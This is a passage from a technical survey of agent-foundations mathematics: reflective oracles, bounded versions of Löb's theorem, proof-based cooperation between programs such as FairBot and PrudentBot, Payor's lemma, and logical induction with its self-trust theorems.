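*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this by showing that a system that satisfies the original principle cannot give any positive probability to being coherent and satisfying the inner one. The work came out of an attempt, together with Christiano and Fallenstein, to build a system that would start with a little confidence in its own reflection principle and increase it by repeatedly updating on the principle, a plan the result ruled out. In the comments, someone asked whether allowing a small error ε in the inner principle would help. People who replied recalled an argument of Christiano's that no small ε works if the principle has to cover all statements at once, but they asked someone to check it.

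### An oracle that may answer at random

The work on probabilistic logic led to a device that handles a simpler kind of question, about what programs output. An ideal Bayesian agent considers every possible world and works out what each of its actions would lead to there. This is a problem when the world contains another agent doing the same thing. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each could predict the other, the mismatcher would play the opposite of whatever the matcher was going to play, and the matcher would foresee this and switch. If each simulates the other, both run forever. A halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, does not help,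 because it cannot in general predict a program that also uses the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this with an oracle that answers whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

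The oracle avoids the liar paradox because it can answer some questions at random. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed. The contradiction disappears exactly at the threshold, as it does for the 30 per cent sentence.

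Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists by applying Kakutani's theorem again. A more elementary proof works for a finite set of programs that consult the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times. It turns their questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Any method for finding equilibria can therefore answer those questions.

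### Two agents that reason about each other

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, needs only one question. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of the outcomes of the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program E that simulates both outcomes and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, the scaled utilities could be 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0.

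In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher wins with probability q if it plays heads and 1 − q if it plays tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q. By the same calculation, the mismatcher's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. So the matcher asks the oracle whether q is above one half, and the mismatcher asks whether 1 − p is above one half.

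Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads. Suppose q is above one half. The oracle tells the matcher yes, so the matcher always plays heads and p = 1. The oracle then tells the mismatcher no, so the mismatcher always plays tails and q = 0, a contradiction. If q is below one half, then p = 0 and so q = 1, another contradiction. So q must be exactly one half, and the same reasoning shows that p is too. Both agents ask about a probability that is exactly at the threshold, and the oracle's random answers make each of them play heads half the time. Neither agent needs its own source of randomness or has to simulate the other endlessly.

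These probabilities are also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that the strategies of such agents form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. Every equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle. If two drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, one oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right. Classical game theory starts from a list of players, whereas each of these agents treats its opponent as part of the program that describes the world.

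### Trust by foresight

Reflective oracles also have the procrastination problem found in probabilistic logic. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a sequence of agents, each of which presses a button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. At every step, the only consistent probability that the current agent or a later one presses the button is 1. When the probability is exactly 1, the oracle may give the answer that lets an agent leave the button alone. It may do this at every step, so the button may never be pressed. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions matter very little, and trying to prove that the agents then act optimally.

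In 2024 Abram Demski, who continues to work on tiling, pointed out that tiling results based on reflective oracles would not meet the Vingean principle. The oracles give probability theory the tools for self-reference it had lacked, so an agent can have hypotheses about agents like itself. But they do this by assuming that a program can look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. In the register example, A1 could query the oracle for the pair A0 will write and approve A0 because the answer is 2 and 6, so its trust would depend on foreseeing A0's action. Demski added that our universe does not seem to allow this kind of computation.

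### Recent work on agents inside their environment

The oracles have found more use in the theory of universal agents. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI or its equal. If its hypotheses also include programs with access to a reflective oracle, the resulting "reflective AIXI" can consider environments that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits Leike and colleagues with the 2016 proof that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's behaviour, although there is no general way to tell when a guess is final.

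*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach for this reason. Because reflective AIXI is limit computable, it has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and whose guesses improve the longer it runs. Nobody has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm. This weakens Demski's point about feasibility, but only in principle, because there is no limit on how long the guesses take to become good. It doesn't address his objection about foresight.

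*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the oracles to a long-standing problem in game theory. Bayesian players can learn to predict one another only if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other actually uses. This is difficult because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside that set. The paper constructs a set of limit-computable strategies that meets the condition for every computable game. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players do not know which game they are playing.

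*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour. One such agent, Self-AIXI, has beliefs about which policy it is running, and its guarantees hold only if its true policy is among those it considers. The paper shows that reflective oracles can meet this condition, as can a variant it introduces, the reflective universal inductor.

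## Bounded proofs: Löb's theorem survives and becomes a tool for cooperation

Real machines lack the power that a reflective oracle gives programs, and each can search only a limited number of proofs before it has to act. This limit looked like a possible way around the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while a limited agent relies only on proofs within its limit.

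### Why a length limit looked promising

Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols. For any particular k, only finitely many strings are that short, so T can check them one at a time, as PA did with each number that might code a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. So for each k, T proves every instance □_k φ → φ of the bounded soundness schema, even the one for 1 + 2 = 5.

In the register example, suppose A0 searches only for proofs of at most a million symbols. T can then check every string up to that length and rule out that A0 will find a proof of S(1, 1). Andrew Critch, a mathematician at MIRI, reported in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people had told him they expected such limits to remove the strange behaviour that Löb's theorem produces.

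Even with an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10^1,000,000 strings a million symbols long, so a proof that rules them out one at a time is far longer than anything A0 could read. A1 has a limit as well.

### The price of trusting short proofs

Logicians had already asked how far this proof length could be reduced. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols in T ends in a contradiction. A1's claim about the pair 1, 1 is nearly the same statement. Because T refutes S(1, 1), a proof of S(1, 1) can be extended to a contradiction in a few more lines. A contradiction can be extended to a proof of S(1, 1) just as quickly.

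For each n, T proves Con_T(n). According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial in n would be enough. Pudlák later proved that a polynomial is enough.

In PA, the shorter proof works by defining truth for short formulas. Every formula in a proof of n symbols has at most n symbols. Tarski's theorem prevents PA from defining truth for all its formulas, but PA can define truth for formulas of at most n symbols, and the length of the definition grows only polynomially with n. PA then proves that its axioms of that size are true and that its inference rules preserve truth, so no proof of n symbols can end in a contradiction.

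Each n needs its own definition of truth and therefore its own proof. No single proof covers every n, because "for every n, Con_T(n)" is the statement that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

This means that a parent agent can approve a successor if the parent's limit is larger by a suitable polynomial. Each successor in a line of such agents then has a smaller limit than its parent, much as the earlier agents descended through T+n. To avoid the descent, a parent with limit n would have to approve a successor with the same limit, and so would need a proof of Con_T(n) of about n symbols. Friedman's lower bound does not exclude such a proof, and neither does the stronger bound of about n/log² n that Pudlák reports for a proof system with one extra rule. Whether proofs this short exist is an open question, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*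 (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

Trusting successors with stronger theories appears to require much longer proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T plus the axiom "T is consistent". *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if conjectures of this type are true, any proof we could show somebody who accepts only a weak theory would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Such a proof might not convince her to stop looking for a contradiction. Pudlák warns that such a conjecture must be extremely hard to prove, since for theories sufficiently weaker than T it would imply P ≠ NP, which is also unproved.

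### Critch's parametric theorem

Designers want a single safety proof that covers a family of agents, one for each limit k. Critch (2016) showed that Löb's theorem applies to such proofs, and published the result in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

> **Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T ⊢ "for every k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

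If p does not mention k, the bounded theorem adds little. In that case, "for every k, if p has a proof of at most k symbols, then p" is equivalent to □p → p, so the ordinary theorem applies. The bounded theorem covers a new case when p is about an agent whose proof-length limit is k.

How fast f must grow depends on two lengths. Writing the number k takes about lg k symbols, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, T can prove that φ has such a proof in at most E(ℓ) symbols. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed E(c × lg k). Critch assumed that E grows in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a concrete version of PA and showed that it suffices. Any fixed power of lg k eventually falls below k, so f(k) = k grows fast enough.

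The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that outgrows every multiple of lg k but grows slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. **L(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} L(k) → p(k)), for every k.** Gödel numbering provides such a formula L, as before.
2. **□_{g(k)} L(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k), for all large k.** Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can prove this fact in E(g(k)) symbols, and line 1 then turns the two proofs into a proof of p(k). The total stays below f(k).
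3. **□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), for every k.** This is the hypothesis.
4. **L(k), for all large k.** Lines 2 and 3 give □_{g(k)} L(k) → p(k), which is L(k) by line 1.
5. **□_{g(k)} L(k), for all large k.** The proof of line 4 has some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols, and g(k) eventually exceeds the total.
6. **p(k), for all large k.** This follows from lines 2, 3 and 5.

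The obstacle therefore returns for any design with an adjustable limit. If one argument in T showed, for every k, that A0 with limit k can be trusted about the pair 1, 1, then T would prove S(1, 1) and would be inconsistent. Letting the statement vary with k does not help, because T can trust the successors' proofs of p(k) across the whole family only if T already proves p(k) for all large k, by a proof short enough to find without the successors.

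Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that k̂ might be a nonstandard number, because an agent that reasons in PA cannot tell which model of PA it is in. The agent would then have to search forever before the theorem applied to it. But "there is a number k̂" is a claim about which proofs exist, made from outside T, so k̂ is an ordinary number whatever models T has. Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem that way, and the proof checker Lean has verified their proof. Part of Stevens's worry remains, however, because their method does not calculate k̂, so a programmer cannot learn from the theorem how large a limit to set.

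### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from trusting its successor, can also help two agents trust each other. The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

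Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. Several game theorists proposed a program that cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. No program can exploit CliqueBot, but it defects against a version of itself with slightly different code. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

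Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When FairBot meets FairBot, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Vladimir Slepnev had found that, by Löb's theorem, they cooperate.

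Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA can represent both programs, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.

- Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
- A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
- It follows that □(A and B) → (A and B).
- By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate. In the register example, A1 could not obtain □S(1, 1) → S(1, 1) because S(1, 1) is a fact of arithmetic that no program can change. Here, A and B are facts about what the two programs do. The programmers made □A → B and □B → A true by how they wrote the code, and cooperation follows by Löb's theorem.

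The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even reason in different theories, as long as the theories share a core strong enough for the argument. For example, they would still cooperate if one reasoned in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain a point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, PA cannot prove that no such proof exists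 without proving its own consistency. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

### Cooperation within a length limit

Barasz and colleagues proved most of their results for agents with no limit on proof length, and remarked that bounded versions would work with the right parameters. According to MIRI's announcement of Critch's report, some readers objected to such infinite methods and doubted that all the results would carry over to finite computations.

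Critch's theorem shows that FairBot still cooperates with itself when its proof search is bounded, provided the bound is large enough. Let FairBot_k be the version that searches only proofs of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so T proves "for every k, □_k p(k) → p(k)" from the program's definition. By the theorem, T then proves p(k) for all large k. The proof is only about lg k symbols longer than some fixed length, so it fits within the limit and FairBot_k finds it. Löb's argument keeps the proof short by avoiding an endless series in which each program must prove that the other has a proof that it has a proof, and so on.

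Critch contrasts this with earlier cooperative programs, which depended on testing whether two programs were equal. Changing a variable name or adding a comment defeats such a test without changing what can be proved about how the program acts. The opponent's implementation matters only to the extent that it lengthens the proof.

Duclaux and colleagues gave bounded PrudentBot a single limit k for both of its searches. To cooperate with FairBot_k, it needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search of k symbols fails. Whether it can find one depends on the open question of whether T can prove Con_T(n) in about n symbols. If T can, bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_k and with itself; otherwise, both pairings end in mutual defection. Pudlák's polynomial bound suggests that a larger limit for the second search would replace PrudentBot's extra axiom.

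Löb's theorem can also lead programs to defect. FairBot_k's mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. For large k, two of these mirror programs defect against each other, by the same argument that makes two FairBots cooperate. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in 2022 what happens when FairBot_k meets its mirror image, and Duclaux and colleagues found that FairBot_k defects while the mirror program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a proof gives another proof of the same length and turns each program into the other, so their two searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would have a proof that the mirror program cooperates even though it defected, which is impossible because T is sound. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

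Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example in the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". For large k, this program defects against everybody, even a program that always cooperates, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected it to cooperate. A proof that the program defects also proves the conditional, because the condition is then false. So if there is a short proof that it defects, it defects, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect when k is large.

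### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a route to cooperation that does not use Löb's theorem at all.

> **Payor's lemma.** If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) lets x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it has a proof that it will. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. Each line is again a theorem of T.

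1. **x → (□x → x).** This is a tautology, because whatever is true follows from any condition.
2. **□x → □(□x → x).** By P1, line 1 has a provable proof, and P2 moves the box onto both sides. If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. **□(□x → x) → x.** The hypothesis.
4. **□x → x.** From lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. **□(□x → x).** From line 4 by P1. The group is provably trustworthy.
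6. **x.** From lines 5 and 3. The group cooperates.

Löb's theorem could have finished the proof from line 4, but the lemma does so with only P1 and P2, without P3 or a self-referential sentence like L. P3 is the most laborious condition to verify. Its bounded version accounts for about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in the Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues, most of which language models wrote. The programs are still self-referential, because their decision to cooperate depends on proofs about that same decision.

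For ordinary provability, the lemma may not give agents anything new. By the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so a program that looks for a proof of □x → x succeeds exactly when one that looks for a proof of x does. According to a later note in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor's five constructions there may be closer to plain use of Löb's theorem than they first seemed.

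Abram Demski has given up trying to build tiling agents on Löb's theorem, and *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains why he prefers Payor's lemma. Löb's theorem means that a reasoner can trust its own belief in x only when it already believes x. That cannot hold for probabilities, because someone may be almost sure that their probability for x is accurate and still think x unlikely. Demski also finds Löbian cooperation fragile, because it can depend on exactly which theory each agent uses, even if every agent is confident that all the theories are sound. Cooperation between FairBots with different theories is less sensitive to the choice of theory than this suggests, but the theories must still share a core.

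Demski thinks that a version of Payor's lemma for probabilities is more likely to work. The equivalence between the two approaches depends on Löb's theorem, so it would fail for probabilities, and the lemma might then permit cooperation that Löb's theorem cannot. In a post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Payor's Lemma* page, Yudhister Kumar argues that the lemma holds in a self-referential probabilistic logic. Demski has not yet derived a general decision procedure from the lemma. The strategy that Critch suggested assumes that the agents already know what counts as cooperation, which an agent facing an unfamiliar problem would have to work out.

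### Programs that read each other's code

In practice, programs that read each other's code have mostly relied on cruder methods. In the AXRP podcast episode *49* (2026), on program equilibrium, host Daniel Filan recalled a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many entries cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you". A defector can copy such a string. Filan admitted that the rule does not quite make sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing when a program has little time to analyse its opponent. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write the programs, and found that the models produced code that parses the opponent's program and adapts to it.

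Duclaux and colleagues instead worked out what proof-based programs would do. They took eight small programs, including FairBot_k, its mirror image and the two constant programs, and proved the result of every pairing, because running the searches would take far too long. Two pairings depend on the open question about finite consistency. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below assume that the searches in question fail.

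They then treated the choice of program as a game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 for each player. There is also a group of equilibria in which both players always cooperate and each gets 2, and one mixed equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18 and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. FairBot_k is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with a probability of at least 1/9.

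To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated programs that meet at random, with those that earn more than average becoming more common. Every population that started from a random mixture reached full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the two open pairings, 95.9 per cent did. The constant cooperator often survived too. Defectors can invade a population of only constant cooperators, but no program in the set earns more against FairBot_k than FairBot_k itself does. The set is small and the researchers chose it, though they got similar results with three larger sets.

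They also varied how much each program learns about its opponent. Instead of the source code, a program receives the probability that it faces each of the eight programs. It cooperates if the combined probability of those it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, called its caution. Transparency, from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At a caution of 0.8, with information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 is enough, or 0.07 if the information comes from similarities in the code. Programs with a caution of 1, which cooperate only when they are certain, need full transparency.

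## Logical induction and its form of self-trust

A proof-based agent with a limited search often stops without finding a proof either way. FairBot then defects, and an agent considering a successor does not build it. A mathematician in the same position would still have an opinion. She might be fairly sure that a large number is prime because it has no small factors, and plan on that basis. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows.

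### Uncertainty that no observation can settle

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI give the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and we could settle this by looking at the coin. Or we might know the input and still be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, which we can only settle by doing the calculation.

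Standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is 7" is a theorem, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out this problem in 1950. The reflective probabilities of Christiano and his colleagues have the same defect, because they give every theorem probability 1 from the start. Some philosophers proposed suspending the rule until somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open which probability to use in the meantime.

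The gap mattered to MIRI because an agent judging its successor must form beliefs about a computation it lacks the resources to run. Garrabrant and colleagues argued that researchers had no good model of a limited reasoner that thinks about itself, because formal logic is poorly suited to self-reference and probability theory does not cover logical uncertainty.

It was also unclear what would count as a solution. The team collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner, and some of them conflict. For example, no computable method can be logically consistent in the limit and also grow certain of every true statement of the form "for every m, ..." as it checks more cases. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists twelve properties that the team's method has. The team designed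 it to have only two of these, that a program can carry it out and that nobody can exploit it in practice. The other ten follow, including self-trust, which means that a reasoner working on a hard problem should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

### Prices, traders and limited losses

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share of a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent.

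- **A deductive process** publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for instance, the list might contain everything that PA proves in at most n characters.
- **A market** is a computable sequence of prices. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1.
- **A trader** is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. It must be efficiently computable, which here means that its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

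Most sentences are still undecided on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. The definition therefore considers every plausible world for that day, meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

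> **Logical induction criterion.** A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

In one of the paper's examples, a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents on a given day, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. For each share it sold, it owes a dollar if the sentence is true.

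Until the deductive process reaches 1 + 1 = 2, the plausible worlds include one in which that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. In that world, the trader owes $4 and is down $6.47 overall. Once the process reaches the theorem, the four shares are worth $4 and the three sold shares cost nothing. The trader then profits in every remaining plausible world, by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false.

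Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader is never down more than $5. It is up $50 by day 100 and $500 by day 1,000, and it exploits the market because this profit keeps growing, which a single profit would not. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for a theorem must rise towards a dollar.

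Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5, and its shares are worth at least $10 in every world where "φ or ψ" holds. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor's prices converge and that, in the limit, they obey the laws of probability.

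### Running ahead of the proofs

A program that waited for each proof and then set the price to 1 would also be right in the limit, but a logical inductor can give theorems high prices before they are proved. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, tends to 1. If this price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again, earning at least five cents each time. The wait might be enormous, but the trader risks only a dollar at a time.

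When no efficient trader can find a pattern in which statements of a sequence are true, their prices settle at the frequency of true statements. For example, if far-off digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

It follows that a logical inductor can come to trust PA's bounded consistency without the long proofs PA needs to verify it. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows, and let the sentence for day n be "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols". If PA is consistent, each of these sentences is a theorem, and the logical inductor's probability for the day's sentence tends to 1, long before anyone could carry out the finite check that proves it. In the register example, such a reasoner becomes nearly certain that A0 will not find a proof of S(1, 1) within its limit, without the long proof of finite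 consistency. The same holds for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent.

However, PA neither proves nor refutes the general statement "PA is consistent", and a logical inductor's limiting probability for any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor is nearly certain of each case but unsure of the general statement, much like Weaver's actor.

### Finding the prices

The algorithm's prices depend on the trades, and the trades depend on the prices. A trader that could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. But if the amount traded must vary continuously with the price, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another makes no trade at some price in between.

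On day n the algorithm works as follows.

1. **List the traders.** It goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, so that every efficient trader appears somewhere. A program that overruns its limit makes no trade. Only the first n traders take part on day n.
2. **Give each one a budget.** For b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it makes a copy of each trader and scales down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
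3. **Combine them.** It adds up all the orders, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader number k with budget b. With these weights, all the traders together can lose at most two dollars.
4. **Set the prices.** It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day in any world.

The combined trader can therefore never gain more than a dollar. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would do so too. The combined trader would share in that copy's unlimited gains, while the other copies could lose at most two dollars between them. It would then gain more than a dollar, which is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

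The last step uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can make money. The algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough.

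Suppose only two traders deal in φ today. At price p, the first buys 0.8 − p shares and the second buys 0.2 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Their orders are weighted by 1/4 and 1/8. At 60 cents the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4, and each order counts as 0.05 after weighting. The orders cancel, so the price is 60 cents. If sentences of this kind keep turning out true, the second trader loses money on its sales until its budget is gone, and the price moves towards 80 cents.

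### What a logical inductor can know about itself

PA can describe any program, including the one that computes the prices, so a sentence can mention its own price. The theorems about introspection and self-trust concern such sentences. In both theorems, φ₁, φ₂, ... is a sequence of sentences that a program can write down efficiently. "Computed from the prices" means computed efficiently and continuously, as a trader's orders are.

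> **Introspection.** Let aₙ and bₙ be probabilities computed from the prices, and let δₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions that tends to 0. Then there are positive fractions εₙ, also tending to 0, such that for every n:
> - if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
> - if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

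If today's price of φₙ is clearly inside an interval, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is inside, and if it is clearly outside, the inductor is nearly certain that it is outside. The theorem does not cover prices within δₙ of an endpoint. The reflection principle that Christiano and his colleagues proved consistent in 2013 required complete certainty for all sentences at once, which no program can achieve. The introspection theorem allows a vanishing error, so an inductor that a program can compute is able to satisfy it.

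The gap at the endpoints is enough to handle the liar paradox. Let the sentence for day n be "on day n my price is below 30 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sentence's price on day n tends to 30 cents as n grows, which matches the probability of 30 per cent in the earlier system. The price gets so close to 30 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

The paper uses two more definitions to describe trust in later beliefs. The expected value Eₙ(X) of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of the prices on day n of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". A deferral function f maps each day n to a later day f(n), which a program must be able to compute in time polynomial in f(n). The later day can be very far off.

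The theorem also uses a soft switch Sₙ, which equals 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, equals 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ, and rises linearly in between. The notation [φₙ] means 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

> **Self-trust.** Let pₙ be probabilities computed from the prices, and let δₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions. Then
>
> Eₙ([φₙ] × Sₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Sₙ),
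>
> where ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side tends to 0 as n grows.

Let pₙ be 0.95, and suppose the inductor now assigns a 20 per cent probability to later putting φₙ clearly above 95 per cent. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. By the theorem, up to the vanishing error, the inductor now assigns at least 19 per cent to φₙ being true and its own later probability for φₙ being that high. Dividing by the 20 per cent shows that its current probability for φₙ, conditional on later being more than 95 per cent sure of it, is at least about 95 per cent. This holds even if its current unconditional probability for φₙ is low.

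A related theorem is that the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) goes to zero as n grows. So in the limit, a logical inductor does not expect to assign a sentence a higher probability later, because if it did, it would already have raised its current probability.

### The formula of 2013, and Löb's theorem

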